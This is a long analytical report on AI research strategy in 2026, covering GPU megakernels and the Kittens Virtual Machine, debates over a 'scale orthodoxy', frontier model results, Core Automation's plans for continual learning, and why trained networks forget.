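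On the B200, the megakernel reached only about half of the theoretical limit of 3,000 passes a second. Loading parameters was no longer the main problem, since the chip spent only 30 of the 600 microseconds in each pass waiting for them, compared with 250 moving intermediate results from one step to the next. The test also covered only one user, a 32-token prompt and a very small model, and few businesses use a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars this way.

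### An interpreter on the chip

Because fusing a hundred operations into one program by hand would be very hard, Spector and colleagues put an interpreter on each of the GPU's processors. An interpreter is a program that reads a list of instructions and carries them out. The first megakernel needed only seven kinds of instruction, each covering a step such as part of the attention calculation. Python code on an ordinary processor writes the lists in advance, and the GPU can reuse them for hundreds of passes.

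Interpreters are usually slow because reading an instruction can take longer than carrying it out. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues explain in *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* that this one is fast enough because AI instructions are so large. Each takes dozens of microseconds to carry out, so the time spent reading it hardly matters.

The interpreter saves time by loading parameters for the next instruction while the current one is still finishing. To make room for them, it divides each processor's fast memory into 13 pages of 16 kilobytes each. An instruction requests the pages it needs and releases each one as soon as it can, and the interpreter passes the free page to the next instruction.

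With separate kernels, the GPU ensures that earlier results are ready before the next kernel starts. A megakernel has no such guarantee, so it keeps counters in main memory. Each instruction adds one to a counter when it finishes, and any instruction that depends on its result waits for the counter to reach the right number. The counters also allow finer timing than separate kernels do. For example, one step in each Llama layer produces its result in four chunks, and work on a finished chunk can begin before the others are ready.

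Larger models serving many users waste time for a different reason. *We Bought the Whole GPU* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, September 2025) describes a megakernel that runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama on eight H100s. With 8,192 sequences in a batch, a pass takes about a quarter of a second. If each of the model's 80 layers needed seven kernels, a five-microsecond delay per kernel would waste only about 1% of the pass. The bigger problem is that some steps keep the arithmetic circuits busy while others wait for memory or for the links between chips, so running the steps one after another leaves much of the hardware idle.

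The megakernel overlaps these steps, and Spector and colleagues switched off each technique in turn to measure its effect:

| Technique | Speed lost without it, batch of 1,024 | Speed lost without it, batch of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Loading data early for the next instruction | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Giving the next instruction to whichever processor is free | None (1.9% faster without it) | 14.2% |
| Running different kinds of instruction side by side | 0.1% | 6.4% |

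On 65,536 prompts from real conversations, the megakernel processed 23,468 tokens a second, 22% more than the 19,170 processed by SGLang, a program many companies already use. Spector and colleagues acknowledged that expert tuning of SGLang could affect the comparison. Their code was far from a product. They warned that a different compiler or GPU setup could cause problems, and said they had no plans to support the code.

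They had also found it very hard to design a new instruction set for each model and to debug the timing across chips. They wanted a more general instruction set, with more decisions made by ordinary code outside the GPU, and thought this might make megakernels practical for training too. Supporting a new type of chip could then be as simple as rewriting the interpreter.

### The Kittens Virtual Machine

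A year later, Flapping Airplanes announced the Kittens Virtual Machine, which closely fits that plan. A virtual machine is a program that carries out instructions for a processor that doesn't physically exist. The Kittens Virtual Machine has its own instructions and is persistent, meaning it starts once and keeps taking new work instead of shutting down after each job.

Running several jobs on one chip at the same time could be valuable when they use different parts of it. The small Llama model keeps the memory busy for 740 microseconds per token and the arithmetic circuits for about 6, so a second job that does a lot of arithmetic on little data could run while those circuits are idle. The saving shrinks when both jobs use the same part of the chip, and they always have to share each processor's fast memory.

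Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, describes the company's demonstration of a megakernel framework that ran efficient forward and backward passes while playing the 1993 video game *Doom*. Only training needs a backward pass, so the framework goes beyond the Stanford megakernels, which could only run finished models. Programmers have a long-running joke of getting *Doom* to work on every kind of device, but here it also shows that an unrelated program can share the chip with training.

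Barber, an engineer at Meta, thinks the demonstration helped the company raise its $1 billion. But a demonstration like this can't show how much faster a real training run would be. The company does not appear to have released a paper, code or benchmarks since. Someone outside the company quickly posted an open-source imitation, but measuring its speed would not show how fast the original is.

A convincing benchmark would compare the Kittens Virtual Machine with well-tuned existing software by training the same standard model on the same chips. Existing software leaves some room for improvement. Meta reported that it used 38% to 43% of its H100s' peak arithmetic speed when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, so perfect software would have made that run at most 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. Asher Spector's example of getting 10% more from each chip is well within that limit.

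### Competition from compilers and AI agents

Mirage Persistent Kernel, which Xinhao Cheng and colleagues presented at the systems conference OSDI in 2026, is a similar system with published measurements. Its compiler takes an ordinary description of a model, splits the work into tasks small enough for one of the GPU's processors, and works out which tasks depend on which. It then generates the megakernel automatically, whereas Spector's group had to design the instructions for its two Llama megakernels by hand.

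Cheng and colleagues found that their system responded up to 1.7 times faster than systems that use separate kernels. In an early test on Nvidia's older A100 chip, it cut the time per token for an 8-billion-parameter model from 14.5 to 12.5 milliseconds. Loading the parameters takes at least 10 milliseconds, so the system removed nearly half of the avoidable delay.

| | Stanford megakernels | Mirage Persistent Kernel | Kittens Virtual Machine |
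|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for | One Llama model each | Many language models | Several kinds of work at once |
| Backward pass for training | No | No | Demonstrated |
| Best published gain | Over 1.5 times SGLang's speed (small model), 22% (large model) | Up to 1.7 times shorter response time | None |
| Public code | Yes | Yes | None known |

The published gains aren't directly comparable, because the models, chips and baselines differ. The Kittens Virtual Machine would do something Mirage's published results don't cover if it can speed up training, but if its advantage is mainly in running finished models, Mirage is a free competitor.

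AI agents that write kernels are another threat. According to Barber, a company called Hyperstition already generates fast kernels for many kinds of models. Together AI, a cloud company, has built a compiler in which agents optimize a model's code. In its tests, agents that started from strategies written by experts did worse than agents told only to "make this forward pass as fast as possible".

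Together AI also gave agents a simplified standard description of the program instead of its full source code. The agents spent less time reading, but the description couldn't express some of the best optimizations. A virtual machine with a fixed set of instructions could have the same weakness. But the developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for AI models, argue that agents work better with a shared foundation because they don't have to rebuild the tools for checking a program every time. The Kittens Virtual Machine might be useful as such a foundation even if agents write most of the code that runs on it.

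### Do new learning methods need new software?

The founders argue that standard software frameworks make some data-efficient algorithms impractical, and they use FlashAttention as an example. Tri Dao and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as a faster way to calculate attention. For each token, attention gives every token i in the passage a score s_i and takes a weighted average of the information v_i that each one carries:

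output = sum of (e^(s_i) × v_i) / sum of e^(s_i)

A passage of 16,384 tokens has 268 million pairs of tokens. A typical model calculates 32 scores for each pair in every layer, and these scores take up about 17 gigabytes. The older method moves this much data to or from main memory four times because it uses separate kernels. One writes the scores, the next reads them and writes back the weights, and a third reads the weights to calculate the average. On an H100, those transfers take about 20 milliseconds per layer, while the arithmetic takes about 11.

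FlashAttention avoids nearly all of this traffic. It loads a small tile of the passage into fast memory, calculates the scores there, adds their contribution to the two sums in the formula, and discards the scores. It also tracks the largest score so far to keep the numbers from growing too large. During training, it recalculates the scores for the backward pass because this is faster than storing them.

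The result is about three times as fast and uses 10 to 20 times less memory, according to the university lecture *Efficient training (cont’d) & inference* (Vu, 2026). It also let models work with passages of up to 16,000 tokens, which improved the models' quality.

FlashAttention supports the founders' argument by showing that older software made long passages look impractical even though the mathematics was fine. A laboratory that relied on that software could have abandoned a good idea. The 14-fold gain from ThunderKittens on linear attention suggests that this problem is worst for unusual designs.

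Methods that learn from one example at a time could lose even more time to kernel delays. The Tiny Recursive Model, which learned Sudoku from a thousand puzzles, runs up to 672 layers of calculation per puzzle. If each layer took seven kernels with five-microsecond delays, each puzzle would require about 24 milliseconds of delay and roughly one millisecond of arithmetic. Training on 500 puzzles at once reduces the delay to about 5% of the total time, so standard software handles large batches well. But a learner that changes after every experience, as a person does, can't process them in batches. A persistent megakernel could make such a method much faster to test.

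FlashAttention is a poor argument for replacing the standard frameworks, though. Dao and colleagues wrote it as a custom kernel that researchers could call from PyTorch, the most widely used framework, and it was quickly adopted. It also gives exactly the same answer as the older method, so it improves compute efficiency but not data efficiency, apart from any benefit of longer passages.

PyTorch has since made this kind of kernel easier to write. Its FlexAttention feature turns a few lines of Python into a single fast kernel for a new variant of attention and produces the backward pass automatically. In PyTorch's own tests, it ran at roughly 90% of FlashAttention-2's speed on the forward pass and 85% on the backward pass, according to PyCon China's *Writing Custom Attention Kernels in Pure Python with FlexAttention*. A researcher with a new idea about attention can usually accept that slowdown.

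FlexAttention helps only with variants of attention, so it is no use for a method that replaces backpropagation. Older kernels also run less efficiently on each new chip. FlashAttention-2 used only about 35% of an H100's peak speed. Together AI's *FlashAttention-3* reports that the next version reaches up to 75%, but that version came out in 2024, almost two years after the chip. A small laboratory with a new method would have to rewrite its own kernels for new chips or accept half the speed.

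Faster software would do little for the data-efficient methods that are already public. In the NanoGPT Slowrun contest, training the best method for nearly four times as many epochs raised its data efficiency only from about 12 to 12.9. The Kittens Virtual Machine can produce a large gain only if there is a much better learning method that is currently too slow to test, and the founders have not publicly described one.

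### What the company has not shown

As of early December 2026, Flapping Airplanes had not released a model, described a learning algorithm or reported any measured gain in data efficiency. In January it planned to publish research as it went. The most detailed public results behind its GPU software still come from Ben Spector's work at Stanford, and anyone can download the code from that work.

One year is a short time for research that Cahn expects to take five to ten years, and the company may have results it would rather keep from competitors. But it could demonstrate progress cheaply, since even the longest runs in NanoGPT Slowrun cost only thousands of dollars in chip time. It could report its score on the contest's data without revealing its methods.

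## Are the large laboratories held back by a "scale orthodoxy"?

GV explained its investment in Flapping Airplanes mainly by criticizing the established laboratories. In January 2026 it wrote that they combine "a marvel of engineering" with "a stagnation of philosophy", and it blamed a "scale orthodoxy". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The large laboratories treat general intelligence as an equation in which more power and computing, plus more data, gives more intelligence.
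2. Their models still lack the "fluidity, efficiency, and robustness" of human intelligence, despite training on more data than a person perceives in a lifetime.
3. The next leap will therefore come from a different approach and not from a bigger cluster.

The remark about a lifetime's data is true of text, though probably not of everything a person sees. More importantly, the conclusion assumes that more scaling won't fix these shortcomings. A model that lacks robustness today might gain it when trained on a larger cluster. GV gives no evidence on this point, but the events of 2026 provide some.

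### Two or three breakthroughs

In Sequoia's announcement, Cahn describes a similar disagreement between scaling and research. People who favor scaling want to put as much money as the economy can provide into larger language models, and they prefer work that pays off in one to two years. People who favor research think general intelligence is two or three breakthroughs away, so they would fund projects that take five to ten years. Cahn concedes that the divide is "far from absolute", since breakthroughs let researchers do more with the same computing power and research also needs chips. He suspects that large companies neglect radical ideas because corporate politics favors fashionable ones.

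Cahn expects data efficiency to define the next wave of AI, but he doesn't identify the other breakthroughs or explain how he arrived at the number. That same month, other partners at his firm, Sequoia, took a very different view in an essay titled *2026*, declaring that "AGI is here, now". They define AGI as the ability to figure things out. They credit it to pretraining (behind the original ChatGPT in 2022), reasoning (introduced with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024) and agents that can work on a task for a long time, which they date to around the end of 2025.

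The two essays define AGI differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But reasoning and long-running agents both came from large laboratories, about a year apart, while those laboratories were scaling as fast as they could. If these count as breakthroughs, they are evidence against the view that breakthroughs need a different kind of company and a decade of patience.

Flapping Airplanes' investors also have financial ties to the large laboratories. GV invests for Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, one of the laboratories GV criticizes. GV's announcement doesn't mention the connection. Sequoia invested in OpenAI before ChatGPT came out, and Menlo Ventures is a large investor in Anthropic. In the Sequoia profile *Sonya Huang*, the partner recalls that a first meeting with OpenAI's Sam Altman made it clear that "scaling the transformer was equivalent to the discovery of fire".

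The announcements are good evidence of what the investors hope for, but they do little to show that scaling is about to stop working, because a fund that thought scale was enough would have had little reason to back a company of 11 people. Still, different partners can sincerely hold different views, and GV's criticism runs against its parent company's interests.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argues that researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but then computing gets so much cheaper that a general method overtakes theirs. In 1997, for example, a chess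 program beat Garry Kasparov largely by searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how good players think.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues against building human knowledge into AI systems by hand, a narrower claim than its reputation suggests. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A new general learning method is compatible with that, and one that uses more computation to learn more from each token is close to what he recommends.

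The lesson does count against some brain-inspired proposals, such as Marblestone's many specialized loss functions, if researchers must hand-code what they think evolution found. It also relies on computing getting steadily cheaper, but the supply of human-written text grows slowly, so the essay gives no reason to expect that a laboratory can keep adding data.

### What the large laboratories achieved in 2026

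OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and had already helped solve long-open problems. Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

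An open problem has no published solution to copy, so these proofs are hard to reconcile with the idea that large models only repeat what they have read. They are less informative about work that, unlike these proofs, a computer can't check. They also don't show how much data the models needed to learn to write them.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That tied it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and brought Google closer to the leading models than it had been since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, Google DeepMind credited the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports. The laboratory found no significant speed-up from AI's contribution to its research. Its explanation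 closely fits the orthodoxy GV describes, though in this case the approach worked.

"Organizational investment" could mean many things, such as hiring researchers or reorganizing teams, so the account doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. The company's explanation also changed quickly. By the end of November, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

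### What the best models still lack

Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the era of scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the era was ending. He described an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and he expected another age of research, this time with very big computers.

Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a second student who also does well but practices for only 100 hours. Sutskever thought existing methods would keep improving but would not produce a system that learns like a person, which he estimated was 5 to 20 years away. His own company, Safe Superintelligence, is a bet on that view.

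Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the scaling camp's favorite, had used its argument against language models when he spoke to Patel two months earlier. He agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also depend on a huge stock of human knowledge. In pretraining, a model learns what a person would write next, but it never acts and finds out what happens. Sutton thinks the laboratories are scaling the wrong thing, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, much as search overtook hand-coded chess knowledge.

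Reinforcement learning now gives models some experience of this kind, but mostly before release and on tasks that the developers chose. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this approach makes little sense if human-like learners are close. If a model could soon learn a job as a new employee does, nobody would need to pay for practice versions of Excel and web browsers to train it in advance. This doesn't quite follow, because a company could sensibly pay for skills it can sell this year even if it expected a much better learner in three years.

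All three arguments predate the results of 2026, so recent tests of practical work are more useful. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standard it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

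In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the key findings. These failures of judgment fit GV's complaint about fluidity rather well. But if the two rounds are comparable, one new version of Claude cut the shortfall from 35 points to 18, and Anthropic has not announced a new paradigm.

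Results are similar on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on only 15.8% of projects, though that was up from 2.5% when the benchmark came out.

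In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by a definition that covers only intellectual work at a computer. He writes that its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors and invented facts.

GV's complaint about efficiency has become harder to defend since January, at least for short tasks. The best models now learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than a typical person, although they needed a vast amount of training first. The complaint still holds for long, open-ended work, but the gap there is shrinking. It may not keep shrinking, but so far the trend gives little support to GV's unstated premise.

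### Do the laboratories only scale?

The large laboratories are scaling up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of Flapping Airplanes' October round in a little over nine days.

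The large laboratories also change the design of the models they scale. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, called GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate and lightly looped" model. Stargate is OpenAI's data-center program, and a looped model runs some of its layers more than once, as the Tiny Recursive Model and some NanoGPT Slowrun entries do. If that description is right, OpenAI used both a bigger cluster and an unusual design. OpenAI also reports that Astra is faster than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

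Prices have fallen even faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

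Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts that fall at roughly 725-fold. This is an extreme case, since 13-fold a year comes to only 47-fold over 18 months. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another.

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the decline. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computing. If that compares compound rates, computing gets cheaper by a factor of 13^(1/6), or about 1.5, a year, and other causes must account for the remaining factor of 8.5.

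Some of those causes depend on scale. *The Price of Progress* compared open models to limit the effect of competition, divided out the falling price of hardware, and estimated that algorithms improved about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts this estimate but attributes most of the improvement to distillation from larger models, which have to be trained first.

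Falling prices are also not evidence that models need less data, since Alibaba trained its smallest and cheapest Qwen3 model on as much text as its largest.

### Better methods that mostly help at scale

Training has become more efficient too. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. That looks like decisive evidence that ideas have not stagnated. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

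They took a small Transformer and removed well-known improvements one at a time. Most had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the Transformer. At small scale, all the improvements together, including the Transformer itself, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

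The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It reached 29-fold at a lower loss and about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trends to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, where they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | 72% |
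| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The move to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the total, and both help more at larger scale. At 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress may amount to only a 20-fold gain. Hardware improved about 32-fold in a decade if it followed Moore's law.

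The figures for 2023 are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. If that model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the figures extrapolate to about 100,000 times as much computing power as it used. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and the reasoning models that followed, which have been among the laboratories' most important advances.

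Data quality accounts for another part of the progress, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by combining public training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, which would cost about $17 at the chip prices assumed earlier for Chinchilla. At that scale, better data cut the computing needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

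Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold improvement over six years, but they measured the combined gain at 1.57-fold a year, which is 15-fold over the same period. The better data also came largely from filtering the same collection of web pages more carefully, and there is a limit to how much that can help.

If recipes kept improving by 3.7-fold every six years, they would take about 32 years to become a thousand times more efficient. That is slow enough to give GV's complaint some force. Patel and Han warn against reading the number that way, because the laboratories did a great deal of research on models, much of it into how to scale. Large training runs tend to break down or run out of memory, and researchers found ways to prevent this.

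It is unclear whether improvements have favored scale because learning works that way or because of what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of scale dependence with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 20 does nothing until T grows as well. In a world like that, a small laboratory's clever algorithm would be useless without a large cluster.

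But the same paper suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because computing budgets were growing. Methods suited to a fixed amount of data could then have stayed undiscovered because few well-funded people looked for them. The quick gains in NanoGPT Slowrun, which came mostly from combining known techniques, support this somewhat.

The scale orthodoxy therefore probably lies more in how large laboratories select ideas than in what they believe. They try plenty of ideas, but they have good reason to drop any that don't help their next big model. An idea that helps a model learn more from 100 million tokens may be worth having even if it doesn't help a much larger one.

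### Could a small laboratory find a method that works only at scale?

Suppose the avoidable part of an old method's loss falls with computing power C as a × C^−p, and a new method's as b × C^−q. The new method then needs f times less computing to match the old one, where

f = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

The new method's advantage is the same at every scale if p and q are equal, and grows with scale if q is larger. The table assumes that the two methods are equally good in a one-dollar training run and that q is one and a half times p, which makes the advantage grow with the cube root of C. Costs are based on the chip prices assumed for Chinchilla.

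| Training run | Operations | Cost | Advantage of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical BabyLM model | 6.6 × 10^17 | $1 | None |
| Medium-sized experiment | 10^21 | $1,700 | 11 times |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | $1 million | 96 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 10^27 | $1.7 billion | 1,150 times |

A laboratory that tested this method only in one-dollar runs would reject it. If it also spent $1,700, it would see a large advantage and could measure how fast the advantage was growing. Flapping Airplanes can afford many runs of these sizes, though not one on the scale of GPT-6 Astra.

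The Transformer is an encouraging precedent. Gundlach and colleagues saw its advantage over LSTMs widen in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and its inventors at Google trained the original on eight graphics chips in 2017. Sutskever said in his interview with Patel that researchers need some computing power to test a new idea, but not the largest cluster in the world.

DeepMind's Chinchilla rule corrected an error that came from small experiments. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had used experiments with smaller models to work out how to divide computing power between model size and data. Their rule gives nearly the same results as Chinchilla's at the scales they tested, but following it wastes more and more computing power at larger ones. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to details such as which parameters Kaplan's team had counted. More careful small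 experiments might have caught it, but nobody knew that these details mattered until DeepMind had trained much larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. Gloeckle's team at Meta found this pattern when it trained models to predict several tokens at once. A small laboratory could still find such a method if the harm shrank steadily as its models grew, but not if the benefit appeared suddenly at a scale it couldn't reach.

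Convincing others that a method works may be harder than finding it. A trend measured in cheap training runs still has to be extrapolated to larger ones, and a sceptic can always ask whether the old method had the best settings. Plain gradient descent long seemed much worse than Adam for training Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a recent study that nearly closed the gap with better settings. A large laboratory would want to test a new method itself before paying for it, and to run that test it would have to learn how the method works.

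A large laboratory might also gain more from the method than its inventors. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes, an improvement in the exponent is worth more to developers with more computing power. If Flapping Airplanes published the method in the table, a developer with $1 million to spend on a run would get a 96-fold advantage, while OpenAI would get a more than 1,000-fold advantage. Flapping Airplanes therefore has an obvious reason to keep such a method secret, but doing so would make it harder to prove that it works.

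The same algebra applies to data if C stands for the number of training tokens. A method whose advantage appears only with trillions of tokens would not help the robotics companies and specialist firms that the founders talked about in January. Those customers need a method that works with very little data, and its advantage would be much easier to prove. A robot maker with 500 recordings could compare the new method with its existing one in a few days, without a giant cluster or extrapolation.

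## Is Core Automation making the same bet?

Core Automation is making only partly the same bet. The San Francisco laboratory, which the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded in 2026, also wants models that need far less training data. But its most distinctive aim is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new experience after its initial training without losing what it knew. The laboratory also wants AI agents to do much of its research.

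### Why Tworek left OpenAI

Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees. He worked on GPT-4, ChatGPT and the company's first coding models, and then ran its reasoning models team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He was part of the core group that built o1 and o3, which made reasoning a standard part of leading models.

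He announced his departure on January 5, 2026. In a memo he shared on X, he wrote that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Days later, in an interview for Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), he said that high-risk work had become harder as OpenAI grew more conservative, and that the large AI companies in general had grown more conservative too.

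Other accounts of the departure come from unnamed sources. Wired's sources said OpenAI had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute with Tworek over the direction of research, according to Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*. The Financial Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed this and said foundational research still used most of the company's research computing.

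Tworek gave his technical reasons in another interview that month. According to a written summary, Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), he thinks scaling works and that a model gets good at whatever its developers train it to do. Each quarter, the laboratories find out what their last model was bad at and add data on it. He called this loop powerful but slow, and wondered whether something else could give "more results with less data".

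His larger complaint was that a model can't change itself when it fails. He said it becomes "hopeless pretty quickly", whereas an intelligent being keeps probing a problem until it finds a solution. He now considers continual learning necessary for AGI.

The complaint about probing now looks weak for short tasks. By September, GPT-6 Astra was working out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 by trial and error, without changing its parameters, as long as it could keep its earlier reasoning. The complaint is stronger for work that lasts months. A person reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute takes in about 160,000 tokens a day. A model reading at that pace, with room for a million tokens in its prompt, would run out of space after six working days and then have to rely on summaries and notes.

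### What the company has said and done

The best-known description of Core Automation's plans comes from The Information's early 2026 report on its pitch to investors. According to the report, Tworek was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion to build models that need 100 times less data and learn continuously from experience. The Decoder's summary of the report says the long-term plan included industrial automation, "self-replicating factories" and terraforming planets. Tworek has been much more cautious in published interviews.

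At its public launch, the lab said it was developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and designs that scale better than Transformers. It also said it would become "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It has not said what the algorithms or designs are.

The plan for automation is a little more specific. Sacra's *Core Automation*, a profile by an investment-research firm, says researchers hand an agent a repetitive job such as reviewing papers, setting up an experiment or finding a bug. They then check its work and use what they learn to build the next version. This could suit a search for new learning methods, which involves many small experiments. But in Epoch AI's tests, even the best models tended to reuse existing research ideas, so people would still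 have to supply most of the unusual ones. The large laboratories are also automating their research, with far more computing power.

The company first raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation from investors including Spark Capital, Accel and Nvidia, which also backs Flapping Airplanes. Within weeks it was seeking a valuation of about $4 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise*. Sacra put that round at $300 million to $500 million. In August, Axios (2026) found a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for up to $500 million, and wrote that the company had hired significant talent from laboratories including Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

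As of early December 2026, Core Automation does not appear to have announced that the larger round closed, and it has no known product, paper or benchmark result.

### Why a trained network forgets

When the network learned about penguins, it lost much of what it knew about other animals. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because many skills share the same parameters, so a change that improves one skill can make another worse.

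The problem occurs even in a model with two parameters. Suppose the model multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. It starts with a = 2 and b = 1, and correctly answers 7 for the inputs 3 and 1. For a new example with the inputs 1 and 1, the right answer is 5, but the model gives 3. Gradient descent on the new example alone raises a and b equally until they reach 3 and 2. The model then gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 7 to 11.

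The most reliable remedy is still replay. Here, mixing in the old example leads to a = 1 and b = 4, the only values that get both right. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that language models in continued pretraining needed as little as 5% old text in the mixture when the new text was also English, and about 25% when it was German. With suitable learning rates, the models came close to ones retrained from scratch on all the data. But replay requires the old data, which a firm that rents or downloads a model usually doesn't have.

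Another remedy penalizes changes to parameters that matter for earlier tasks. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017:

total loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) × sum of F_i × (θ_i − θ_i*)²

θ_i* is the parameter's value after the old task, F_i measures how strongly the old answers depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the small example, the old answer changes three times as fast with a as with b, so F is nine times as large for a. With a very light penalty, the model still learns the new example but mostly by changing b.

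| Training | a | b | Old answer (should be 7) | New answer (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new example | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| New example only | 3 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| New example with penalty | 2.2 | 2.8 | 9.4 | 5 |
| Both examples (replay) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The penalty reduces the damage by 40% without the old example. It can't lead to the solution reached with replay, because that solution requires lowering a, and the penalty only discourages raising or lowering a.

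A developer can also put new knowledge in separate parameters, as Jessy Lin's sparse memory at Meta does. A model trained this way still lost 11% of its score on older questions after learning one set of facts. If it lost the same proportion with every new set, it would keep only 31% of its original score after ten sets.

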